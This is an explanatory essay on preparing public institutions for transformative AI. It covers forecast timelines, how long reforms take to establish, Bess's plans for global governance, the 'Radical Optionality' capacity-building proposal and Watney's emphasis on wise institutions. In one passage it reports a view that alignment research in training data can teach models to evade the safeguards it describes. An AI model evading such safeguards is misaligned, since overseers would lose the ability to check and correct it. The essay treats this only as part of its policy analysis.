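# Preparing Institutions for Transformative AI and the Time Available to Do It

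## What institutional preparation means and why its timing matters

Institutional preparation for transformative AI means creating or reforming public bodies, such as legislatures, regulators, courts and international organisations, so that they can still do their jobs when AI begins to change society on a very large scale. It ranges from hiring a few dozen engineers into a ministry to giving the United Nations new powers. People who favour it disagree about which reforms to attempt, and much of that disagreement is about how much time is available. Institutions take years or decades to build, while AI is improving quickly and nobody knows how long governments have to prepare.

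### Terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* gives the definition the organisation adopted in 2016: AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He wrote the note because most readers took the phrase to mean something much milder. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger on that chart than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars.

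Holden Karnofsky, of the same organisation, gave the example of AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a new technology, without human help (reproduced in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*). A system that took over all medical research might qualify as transformative, but a chatbot that drafts letters does not, however many people use it.

This definition is based on AI's effects, so it doesn't give an exact date for crossing the threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), suggests more concrete markers. AI would count as transformative if it could take over from humanity were its aims bad, had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or had doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord accepts that the edges are vague and compares the situation to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't name the step at which they entered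 it but were still right to rope themselves together beforehand.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else falls well short, while one that also surpassed every chemist at chemistry and every diplomat at negotiation would be getting close. AI could be transformative without this level of ability, for example if cheap systems merely matched ordinary office workers and employers bought hundreds of millions of them.

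An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in AI, caused by AI systems speeding up AI research. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Suppose an AI takes over its company's research and cuts the gap between model generations from a year to four months, and the next generation cuts it to six weeks. A parliamentary committee that needs a year to write a report would then be describing a model several generations old.

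That committee has run into the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and bodies that govern it. The problem can arise without an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that large language models, the type of system behind today's chatbots, did not exist nine years before he wrote. A legislature that began a nine-year overhaul of its computing law then would now be finishing a statute for a technology its drafters had not seen when they started.

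An institution, here, is a lasting public body or set of rules with a job to do, such as a food-safety agency or a treaty with inspectors. Institutional capacity is the legal authority, money, skilled staff and information it needs to do that job. An agency with a statutory right to inspect AI companies still lacks capacity if it employs nobody who can interpret what its inspectors find. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options for Europe, lists hiring AI experts into government at near-industry pay among six actions that have to come early, because every other recommendation needs technical skill inside government. Money and staff do not guarantee good decisions. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney wants institutions to be wise as well as capable, meaning that they exercise good judgment under uncertainty.

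Lead time is the time from the decision to create or reform an institution until it does its job competently, which is usually well after the law is signed. If a government needs a year to pass a law setting up an AI testing unit, a second year to fund and recruit it, and a third for the staff to become competent, the lead time is three years. The preparation window is the time from now until transformative AI arrives. Ord's median date for that is 2038, which would give a government starting at the end of 2026 about twelve years.

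### The lead-time condition

A reform helps with the arrival of transformative AI only if its lead time is shorter than the preparation window, or if a half-finished version is useful. Ord writes that plans that mature after the threshold "are likely to be significantly disrupted." By then, the ministry responsible may have lost its power, or the problem it set out to solve may have changed completely.

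The testing unit takes three years to set up, while a treaty organisation with the right to inspect large data centres in every major country takes thirty. If transformative AI arrives in thirty-five years, both will be ready. If it arrives in ten, the testing unit will have been working for seven years, but the treaty organisation will be only a third complete. If it arrives in two, neither will be ready. Lead time counts from the decision to start, so delay matters too. With ten years available, a government could put off the testing unit for almost seven years and still finish in time, but it would have needed to start on the treaty organisation twenty years ago.

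The value of being "a third of the way along" depends on the reform. In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) points to the nations of Western Europe, which in 1950 had just fought a catastrophic war and some four decades later signed the Maastricht Treaty, joining a partial union. He takes this as evidence that small, purposeful changes accumulate like compound interest. The early stages also had effects of their own. The European Coal and Steel Community put French and West German heavy industry under a common authority in the early 1950s, long before the Maastricht Treaty.

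Some long reforms can't be divided into stages that are each useful on their own. A treaty limiting AI development that only half of the leading countries have joined might restrain the cautious ones and leave development to the rest. An inspectorate with legal powers but no competent inspectors may be worse than none if its existence reassures the public. So a thirty-year plan needs a description of what will exist in year three and year ten, and an argument that those things would be worth having if the work stopped there.

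All this treats the window as a known number, which it isn't. Write L for the lead time, W for the window, V for the value of the finished reform, and U for the value of whatever exists if transformative AI arrives first. Then:

expected value = P(W > L) × V + P(W ≤ L) × U

Ord gives the example of a book about AI risk, which he estimates would take about five years to have real impact, including planning, publishing delays and a year or more for readers to absorb it. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five. Even if the book would be worthless after that point, its expected value is still about 80% of what it would be without that risk. Ord once thought there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

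By the same calculation, the three-year testing unit has roughly a nine in ten chance of being finished in time, because Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI starts three years out. The thirty-year treaty organisation has less than an even chance, because his median is well under thirty years away. It could still be the better project if it were valuable enough once finished or useful enough in its early stages, but someone has to make that case. A forecaster who expects transformative AI within two years would rate both projects lower.

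The formula doesn't account for the possibility that V shrinks while the work goes on. Ord argues that the longer the window, the less the world at the end of it will resemble today's, with different governments, different leading companies, and perhaps a different kind of AI. A reform closely fitted to the present can therefore arrive on time and still be the wrong one. Meeting the lead-time condition is necessary for a reform to help, but far from sufficient.

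Ord thinks we are very unlikely to know how much time there is to prepare until events are upon us. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a reason to expect this in the case of an intelligence explosion. Experts who disagree about whether automated AI research will accelerate or plateau also hold different assumptions about how that research works, so new data may not settle their disagreement. Winter and Bullock conclude in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that if governments start building capacity only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. A reform has a latest safe starting date, but nobody can know it in advance. This is a reason to start on something without waiting for certainty, though it doesn't yet favour any particular reform.

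### Where "three or four decades" comes from

A reform programme lasting three or four decades sounds odd in 2026, but it sounded fairly ordinary for most of the previous decade because experts thought human-level machines were roughly that far away.

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence, broadly a machine of human-level ability, would have a 50% chance of existing. The overall median was 2040, and the medians of the separate groups fell between 2040 and 2050, which is 27 to 37 years from 2013. Respondents expected superintelligence to take up to 30 years more.

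Later surveys gave similar or longer waits. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports forecasts from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined answers implied a 50% chance within 45 years that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The late-2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which used a slightly looser definition, gave 2060 as the date for a 50% chance, as did a 2022 survey. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the next edition of the 2022 survey, held in 2023, gave 2047, thirteen years earlier.

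Those middle dates were very uncertain. Respondents in the 2017 paper gave a 10% chance of such machines within nine years, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy thought transformative AI was at least 10% likely by 2036. Anyone who planned for three or four decades was planning for the middle of a very wide range, though that was a respectable choice. Before ChatGPT, even "short timelines" meant something like ten to twenty years, as Helen Toner recalls in an essay that Ord summarises.

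The best-known argument for using those decades came from the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), an article in The Independent prompted by a new Hollywood film, they imagined a superior alien civilisation sending the message "We'll arrive in a few decades." They thought humanity probably wouldn't just reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but that this was more or less how it was treating AI, with little serious research on the risks and benefits outside a few non-profit institutes.

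The analogy illustrates well that a few decades' notice is a reason to begin preparing if what is coming is big enough. It is less useful for deciding what to work on, and the four mostly wanted more research. It also differs from the real case in two ways that matter for planning. The aliens announce roughly when they will arrive, whereas the "few decades" for AI was an estimate that could change and later did. The aliens also choose their own date, while people build AI and could in principle build it later.

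Most forecast timelines are now much shorter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on computing power, in the 2030s. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also finds many sceptics.

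### Preparing institutions and making AI safe

Alignment research, a central part of technical AI safety work, is work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Institutional preparation concerns the governments and organisations around those systems. Hawking and his co-authors made nearly the same distinction when they wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all.

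Solving the technical problem of alignment would not by itself prepare institutions for transformative AI. A perfectly obedient AI would help a president who wanted to cancel the next election. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the general case in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where their list of challenges beyond alignment includes new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Institutions also depend on technical research, since even a well-funded regulator cannot certify a system as safe if no researcher has devised a test that would reveal its aims. But the two kinds of work have different lead times, and a breakthrough in the laboratory does not speed up the ratification of a treaty.

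### Five positions

Bess would build a comprehensive framework of global cooperation gradually over the coming century, taking precautions in the meantime. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while they acquire the capacity to regulate transformative AI competently if it comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse would work now on the hard-to-reverse decisions that people cannot safely leave to future AI systems. Others would gain time by holding back superintelligence until institutions are ready. Lifland and colleagues, for example, recently called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Still others would rather wait to design institutions until the technology is clearer, because they expect that institutions designed too early will fit the wrong problem.

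## Reform over several decades and what it would require

Michael Bess bases his case for slow reform on rivalry between countries. *Planet in Peril* deals with four technologies that could do damage on a planetary scale: fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI. In the introduction, he argues that efforts to restrain them have failed because each country fears that someone else will get ahead. He thinks that keeping AI aligned with human interests will be "well-nigh impossible" without fundamental changes to this competition. If he is right, a safety rule or a testing agency can help only a little while the competition continues. The best reason to begin slow reform is that nobody knows a quick way to change how great powers treat each other.

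Bess also thought there was time. In 2022 he wrote that AI posed no existential danger yet, and that the worst it would probably do over the next decade or two was take away jobs. He placed general-purpose machines with a broad range of human abilities "three to five decades out", or between 2052 and 2072. In a separate essay, *Democracy in the Age of Automation, Robotics, and Advanced AI*, he supposes for the sake of argument that researchers build an all-purpose robot in perhaps 30 years, perhaps a hundred.

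### Three waves of reform

Bess sorts his proposals into those for the next 10 to 25 years, those for around 2100, and those for a mature system of global governance in 2150.

In the chapter *Do It Now*, he covers measures that he considers politically achievable within two decades. For AI, the immediate task is to prepare for chronic mass unemployment. He also wants the United States to create an Office for Emerging Biotechnology. In *Constructive Moves on the International Front for the Next 25 Years*, he hopes that many other countries will copy this office and that the offices will form a regulatory network. He also proposes a treaty on AI and cyberwarfare and some moderate reforms of the United Nations. These include enlarging the Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise force, and limiting the veto held by each of its five permanent members (the United States, China,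 Russia, France and Britain).

Bess's *Taking the United Nations Up a Notch* proposes an elected World Parliament, a more representative Security Council and a standing UN army by 2100. *Global Government in a World of Democracies and Dictatorships* describes a design for 2150 that replaces the veto with weighted voting throughout the UN and adds a world constitution, a world court and a UN Office for Emerging Technologies.

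Under weighted voting, a country's influence would depend on its population and economic power. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, now has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Large countries have little reason to give real powers to an assembly that counts votes this way. Bess also wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and suggests that the UN could eventually run a global guaranteed minimum income. To keep such a powerful system accountable, he would leave most matters to national governments, divide the executive among several leaders and require large majorities for major decisions.

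Enforcement is the hardest part. Nobody can safely use force against a nuclear-armed great power, so in *Collective Military Security and Economic Sanctions* Bess relies on sanctions, which in extreme cases would be severe enough to make citizens overthrow their own government. This might work against a country slowly building an illegal arsenal. Sanctions look much weaker against a country that expects to have a decisive AI system within a year, since its leaders could reasonably expect to outlast them. Other countries might also depend on that country's AI by then.

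Some critics reject the goal of world government itself. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that a world government could turn totalitarian and that people harmed by its policies would have nowhere else to go. Bess accepts much of this. In *What Could Go Wrong?* he describes one country or bloc capturing the global government, leading to either an "Orwellian superstate" or a planetary civil war. His essay on democracy makes the danger look worse, because he finds it hard to see how anyone could ever bring down a police state with advanced AI. A world government established shortly before such AI arrives would need very good safeguards from the start.

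### How small steps are supposed to add up

The first part of Bess's mechanism is a change in what people regard as possible. A few people try something their contemporaries find odd or utopian, others join them, and eventually it becomes normal. The next group can then try something more ambitious. International institutions have grown in roughly this way since the League of Nations in 1920, and he thinks the world is further along than most people realise. Reformers also don't need everyone to agree with them. The environmentalists of the 1960s never got the economy they wanted, but Bess doubts that any aspect of a modern industrial economy has escaped their influence.

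Second, each partial success brings benefits immediately. Bess writes that the benefits of international cooperation grow "in direct proportion" to the solutions that countries have put into practice. A stronger World Health Organization would help in the next pandemic even if nobody ever wrote a world constitution. Reforms that also help with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons have an advantage over plans that concern AI alone, because they start with a higher U, the value of an unfinished reform, in the earlier formula for expected value.

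One of the book's fictional scenes illustrates both the mechanism and its weakness. *Scared Yet?*, Michael Ray Taylor's review of the book in Chapter 16, describes two teenagers in 2029 who make a virus in a garage and accidentally kill half the world's people. Bess then retells the story in 2054, when eight safeguards built over three decades of work on international rules prevent the disaster. None of the safeguards depends on a finished world government, but they arrive 25 years after the accident in the first version.

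Bess's comparison with compound interest is less helpful to him than it sounds. Compound growth delivers most of its gains at the end. Suppose his programme runs from 2027 to 2150 and transformative AI arrives after 35 years. If progress were steady, the world would have about 28% of the planned gains by then. If institutional strength instead doubled every twenty years, it would have only about 3%:

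(2^(35/20) − 1) / (2^(124/20) − 1) ≈ 0.03

The twenty-year doubling time is only an illustration, but the same thing happens with any process that builds on itself. The more Bess is right about compounding, the more a programme loses if it ends early. A reformer with an uncertain deadline should therefore prefer steps with large early benefits over steps that mainly lay foundations for later ones.

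### European integration, 1950 to 1992

Bess credits "ten thousand small, incremental steps" with getting Western Europe, his main precedent, to the Maastricht Treaty.

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, took a narrow first step by proposing a common authority for French and German coal and steel. *The statist and pluralist challenge* quotes an early draft in which Jean Monnet, the official behind the plan, wanted "a breach in the ramparts of national sovereignty" small enough for governments to accept and deep enough to lead to unity. Six countries signed the treaty in 1951, and the authority started work in August 1952, only 27 months after Schuman's speech. They also signed a treaty for a common European army in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. The six then returned to economic integration and agreed on a common market in 1957.

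During the 1960s the six member states abolished customs duties among themselves, finishing a year and a half early, and their common court ruled that Community law overrides national law. They also went through their worst crisis when French President Charles de Gaulle kept his ministers away from Council meetings for seven months. He wanted a Europe of strong and separate national governments, which CFR Education's *The European Union* contrasts with the idea of ever-closer cooperation. The boycott ended when the other members accepted in practice that a government could insist on unanimity if it had a vital interest at stake.

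Integration slowed in the 1970s. Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined, and voters directly elected the European Parliament for the first time in 1979, but a plan for monetary union by 1980 failed. In 1986 the members, by then twelve, signed the Single European Act, which set the end of 1992 as the deadline for a single market and let them pass most of the necessary laws by majority vote. The Maastricht Treaty followed in 1992 with a timetable for a single currency. Danish voters rejected it at first, and it came into force only in late 1993.

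This history supports Bess on the mechanism. The coal and steel authority was useful within a few years, and later stages reused its basic design of a common executive, court and assembly. The history is less encouraging about speed. Twelve friendly democracies needed 42 years to reach what he calls a partial union, in which they kept their own armies and their vetoes over foreign policy. His plans for 2100 and 2150 go further and involve nearly 200 countries, many of them dictatorships.

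Bess argues in *How to Escape the Sovereignty Trap* that the world can't simply copy the European model, for five reasons: cultural and political differences are greater worldwide than within Europe, the gap between rich and poor is wider, globalisation has caused a political backlash, bodies for cultural integration such as UNESCO are weak, and racism and nativism are rising. These differences can be overstated, though. *European Integration*, which treats the European experience as a useful model for global institutions, points out that Europe's countries also had different languages and currencies and a long history of war to overcome.

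It would be a mistake to stop at culture, however, because AI lacks several other conditions that helped Europe.

The six founders had a more powerful country pushing them to integrate. The United States paid for much of Europe's reconstruction and stationed troops there, and the Soviet Union gave everyone a common enemy. No outside power can play that role for the United States and China. The founders also gained from the bargain almost immediately. France got secure access to German coal, and West Germany got back some of its standing as a normal country. A country that leads in AI, by contrast, would be giving up an advantage by joining a similar agreement.

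Coal and steel were also easier to govern than AI, because they changed slowly and officials could count them in tonnes. Rules from 1951 still made sense in 1961, so Europe could lose years to a crisis and then resume. The six countries pooled their heavy industry but failed to create a joint army. That failure is perhaps the most worrying part of the precedent, because AI is both an industry and a military technology.

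### Amending the UN Charter

Many of Bess's reforms would require amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds of the UN's 193 members (at least 129) must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Abolishing the veto would therefore require each of the five to give up its own. US ratification would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

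UN members have enlarged the Security Council once. By 1963 the organisation had grown from 51 members to more than 110, mostly through decolonisation, but the Council still had eleven seats. Latin American governments had raised the question of enlarging it in 1956. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four seats. The Soviet Union and France voted against and the United States and Britain abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the amendment by August 1965.

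So a large majority can persuade the great powers, and once it has voted, the remaining steps can take less than two years. But the four new seats were temporary and had no veto, so they took very little power from the permanent members. The Assembly set up a working group on a further enlargement in 1993, and more than thirty years later the Council still has fifteen seats. A fair estimate for adding seats is nine years if things go well and more than thirty if they don't, and there is no precedent for removing the veto.

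In *The Other Path to 2100*, Bess considers the views of "realist" scholars, who expect great-power rivalry to continue and global institutions to remain weak. Article 108 is good evidence for their view. Even Thomas G. Weiss of the CUNY Graduate Center, whose endorsement the book's publisher prints, hedges by calling the proposed steps "concrete, and hopefully doable".

Reformers can make some progress without an amendment. In 2022 the General Assembly resolved to hold a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. This makes a veto more embarrassing, but permanent members still cast them.

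### A 35-year calendar

Suppose that work starts in 2027 and transformative AI arrives at the end of 2061, near the middle of Bess's range. Suppose also that the goal, modest by his standards, is for inspectors to be able to check what large data centres are doing in every leading AI country and for an international body to be able to act on what they find.

That body should have dealt with a few minor violations before it faces a major one, so it needs its powers by about year 30. Inspectors need perhaps ten years to be recruited, trained and gain experience, so the inspection treaty has to be in force by year 20. Governments won't accept inspections that nobody knows how to carry out, so a few willing countries have to test the methods on each other by year 15. This requires national agencies with a legal right to enter data centres, and those agencies need competent staff by year 5.

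| Years | What must exist by the end | What it depends on | Its value if work stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (2027–2031) | Trained officials, and national agencies with access to data centres | National laws, money and engineers willing to work for governments | Governments know what companies in their own countries are building |
| 5 to 15 (2032–2041) | Shared testing methods, trial inspections and a first limited treaty | Competent agencies in at least two rival countries | Rivals can check some of each other's claims |
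| 15 to 35 (2042–2061) | An inspection treaty by year 20, then an experienced inspectorate, and enforcement powers by year 30 | Methods that rivals trust, and political agreement | Inspectors can detect violations even if enforcement is weak |

The durations are rough assumptions, and nuclear, ozone and AI institutions have had very different lead times. If anything, the treaty date looks optimistic. Bess uses the Cold War as an example of rivals who learned to cooperate, but the United States and the Soviet Union first accepted limited inspections of each other's military sites in the INF missile treaty of 1987, about four decades into their rivalry.

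Most of these steps have to happen in sequence, with no spare time, so a crisis like de Gaulle's or a rejected treaty like the one for a European army would push the finish past 2061. Charter reform can proceed alongside the other steps. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate were each founded by their own treaty, without a Charter amendment, and an AI inspectorate could begin the same way. Charter reform matters mainly for the last step, when inspectors find a violation by a permanent member or one of its friends and the Security Council has to respond. A reform campaign that went as well as the one for the 1965 enlargement would have to start by about year 21 to be ready by year 30. One that went like the effort since 1993 would miss that date even if it started now.

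Reducing global inequality could become a political requirement for inspections, though it isn't a technical one. Poorer countries have enough votes to block a Charter amendment and may want something in return for their support.

If transformative AI instead arrives in 2038, Ord's median date, that will be year 12 of the calendar. The national agencies should be working by then and some trial inspections may be under way, but there will be no inspection treaty.

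### The gap between the machines and the reform

The main objection to Bess's programme is that, by his own dates, it would take too long. He expected general-purpose machines between 2052 and 2072 and a mature system of governance in 2150, a gap of 78 to 98 years. With Ord's median, the gap is 112 years. Bess calls 2150 speculative and says he chose it to convey how long and slow the process would be, but the reforms would probably come too late even if they took half as long as he expects.

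He answers that governments can take interim measures "to buy ourselves additional precious time". He admits that the larger transformation may never happen and that the world could reach 2150 with much the same institutions as today. Sensible precautions would still improve the world's chances. For AI, these include the treaty on cyberwarfare and more research on safety. In *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents*, he favours a design by Stuart Russell in which a machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it can never be completely certain what they are. This uncertainty is meant to leave people in ultimate control.

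The reply is reasonable, but it makes the interim measures the main plan. If the full system arrives eighty years late, those measures have to get the world through the arrival of these machines and then through several generations of living with them. Some of the measures also face the problem the slow reforms were meant to solve. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bess expects the logic of arms races to push countries and companies to develop powerful machines as fast as possible, with caution a secondary concern. A treaty on AI and cyberwarfare would have to succeed while that race was still going on.

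Bess could also reply that the arrival date of transformative AI isn't fixed. He points out that aircraft went from under 7 miles per hour in 1903 to more than 540 by the end of the Second World War, and some writers expected hypersonic passenger travel by 2000, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. The example is evidence that technology doesn't follow a fixed path. However, supersonic travel stalled largely because it was too expensive for airlines, while companies and armed forces have strong reasons to want more capable AI. Slowing AI down would probably take a deliberate decision to halt or restrict its development.

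A crisis might speed up reform. Bess thinks that AI disasters, among other shocks, could push governments into major changes, as the world wars did. The UN Charter came into force in October 1945, four months after governments signed it, but American officials had been planning a postwar organisation for several years. Governments in a crisis tend to use whatever drafts are available, which is a good argument for doing some of the slow work early. Reform through crisis depends on a disaster that is bad enough to frighten the great powers but leaves them able to act, and nobody can plan on that.

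Domestic interim measures, such as funding safety research and training inspectors, depend least on luck or on trust between rivals. Bess proposed a national office for this kind of work in 2022, but for biotechnology.

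## Build government capacity now and choose the rules later

*Radical Optionality* (April 2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, proposes that governments build capacity first. The main task, in their view, is the domestic measures that Bess treats as a way of buying time. Unlike Bess, who has a destination in mind for 2150, Winter and Bullock don't say what the eventual rules should be, because they don't think anyone can know yet.

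### The argument from four assumptions

Their case starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
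4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

If some oversight is inevitable, a government can only choose how well to regulate. Detailed rules written today would probably be bad, since nobody knows what they would apply to. Waiting until the facts are plain would leave too little time to prepare. Suppose a government needs four years to assemble the staff and secure testing facilities and legal powers. If it starts when the evidence becomes unmistakable, two years before transformative AI arrives, it will be only halfway through when it needs them. It can start now by building what almost any later policy would require. Winter and Bullock's list includes reporting by AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, tests of new models, better security at the companies and, above all, skilled staff.

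Winter and Bullock doubt that a government would see trouble coming earlier than that, because people and institutions are bad at following exponential growth. The International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, which makes it about nine times larger after a decade.

Keeping options open also requires avoiding laws that rule them out. In 2025 the US Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because Congress passes so few laws, only 27 in 2023. Congress probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws with a federal one.

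They give reasons why capacity takes years to build but don't estimate how many years, and the urgency of the whole plan depends on that number.

### Why not trust the market, or regulate now?

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for people who would leave AI to the market. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead. But nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and a transformative AI system might have comparable military importance. They think people who want no new oversight usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become that powerful.

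A more moderate free-market position is to leave AI alone until a national security problem appears. The objection is again the lead time. An unprepared government that panics may impose much harsher rules than necessary, or incompetent ones that harm companies without protecting anybody. People who dislike regulation therefore still have a reason to want competent regulators.

The precautionary principle, in its strictest form, prohibits anything that might endanger the public until its developers prove it safe. Every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so this would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Some scholars defend precaution on the narrower ground that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a small chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that powerful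 AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Prohibiting AI could therefore risk an infinite loss too. They rely instead on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

Even a reader who isn't pessimistic about technology might object that that rule is weak here. Most of the technologies behind it, from the loom to the vaccine, could not have killed everyone, so their good record is poor evidence about one that might. The podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) offers a more practical case against early restrictions when it discusses the danger that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its own rules. Even a government that wants strict rules therefore has to build capacity first.

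Anticipatory governance means predicting where a technology is going and writing rules for it in advance. Winter and Bullock think governments have a terrible record at such predictions and find it hard to change course afterwards. Watney gives an example from AI safety. Two or three years ago, the consensus was that developers should include alignment research in training data so that models would learn what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring developers to include it might now be making AI more dangerous.

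Winter and Bullock also make a political argument to readers who still want strict rules. They wrote in April that a treaty banning development of the most advanced AI had no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future, whereas California and New York had already passed transparency laws. Supporters of a treaty can back modest measures like these while they campaign for the treaty. This seems right, provided that legislators don't treat the modest measures as a reason to stop there.

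### What the remaining 5% must deliver

The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock want governments to spend on keeping options open, which is "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a milder wording, "an extraordinary amount", in *Import AI 456* (2026). Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth its cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

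Write C for the cost of a measure and B for its benefit if it works. With a 5% chance of success, it breaks even when:

0.05 × B = C, or B = 20 × C

Watney estimates that the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would need about $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in President Trump's AI Action Plan. If CAISI has a one-in-twenty chance of working, it would have to deliver $1.68 billion of benefit for each year of funding when it does work to break even. Suppose a badly handled transition would cost a year of American economic output, roughly $30 trillion. A working CAISI would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that loss by 1 in 18,000.

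A competent testing agency could plausibly clear that very low bar. But "a thousand times over" requires $1.68 trillion of benefit for each year of funding, which means cutting the chance of the same loss by 5.6 percentage points. Winter and Bullock could reach their figure by assuming a worse catastrophe, but they don't do the calculation.

The bigger problem is that this reasoning can justify nearly anything. If the possible loss is $30 trillion, the test rejects some proposals. For example, a trillion-dollar programme with a 5% chance of working would have to reduce the danger by 67 percentage points to pass. But if the stakes have no upper limit, any budget passes, and so do opposite policies. A campaigner could claim a 5% chance that banning advanced AI prevents extinction, and an investor could claim a 5% chance that subsidising it prevents the next great pandemic. Winter and Bullock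 reject a similar argument about infinite harm when supporters of precaution use it.

They have a partial defence, because they limit the argument to measures that are likely to do more good than harm and impose almost no burden on innovation. In the 95% of cases where the measures don't help, they are supposed to be merely wasteful. The argument then depends mostly on showing that a measure is harmless. An agency that collects AI companies' secrets might lose them to a foreign intelligence service. If the chance of such a loss were also 5%, and the damage as large as the hoped-for benefit, the expected net benefit would be zero even before staff costs.

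The argument is also stronger for spending money than for spending effort or political capital. A rich government can borrow another $84 million, but it can't easily find another hundred engineers who understand the most advanced AI models. Watney expects people, not funding, to be the main constraint on his own institution-building work. Putting scarce engineers on a project that will probably fail takes them away from one that might succeed, so the project's expected benefits have to exceed those of other work the engineers could do, not just the resources spent on it.

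None of this weakens the practical proposals much, since most of them are cheap enough to justify without a theory of nearly unlimited spending. For example, according to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government an email every few months.

### Wise institutions and small decisions

Caleb Watney, the head of public policy at Coefficient Giving, took up the idea of optionality in July 2026, with more emphasis on judgment. A capable institution can do what it sets out to do, such as control semiconductor exports without accidentally leaving a loophole open for months. But if it lacks wisdom, even a well-staffed agency could efficiently enforce the wrong rule. A wise institution also knows the limits of its knowledge, tries new things, and takes responsibility when its decisions go badly.

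Wisdom is harder to budget for. Watney mainly proposes getting good people into institutions, both inside and outside government, that help them work well together over time. His favourite example is METR, an independent organisation that measures the abilities of AI models. He also wants Congress to have more technical staff, partly so that it can check how the executive branch uses AI.

Like Bess, he thinks a shock, perhaps a major cyberattack, could bring sudden reform. He therefore wants researchers to work out good policies beforehand, down to the legislative language, and get to know the officials who might use them. Otherwise, he thinks, legislators in a hurry could settle for symbolic bills or rules written by the industry.

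Watney also wants both parties to have enough of a stake in the new institutions that neither dismantles them. Biden's reporting rule shows why. According to Winter and Bullock, the companies it would have covered did not object to the basic idea. But some conservatives objected to its legal basis, and the government abandoned it after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Because the danger may be ten years away, an option that lasts only until the next election is of little use.

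The title of Watney's essay comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1955 whether humanity could survive its own technology. As Watney recounts, von Neumann considered banning dangerous technologies but found them too closely connected with useful ones. He had little faith in abolishing war, since the peaceful mood after the First World War had gone within two decades. He would recommend only opportunistic measures taken day by day or year by year, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He expected that new political forms would be needed and that most early guesses about them would be wrong.

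The following decades fit this fairly well. Without a single master plan, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and treaties on nuclear testing and proliferation. But they took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban tests in the atmosphere, and Watney notes that on at least two occasions, avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgment of one Soviet officer. The approach needed so much luck that governments can't be confident it would work again.

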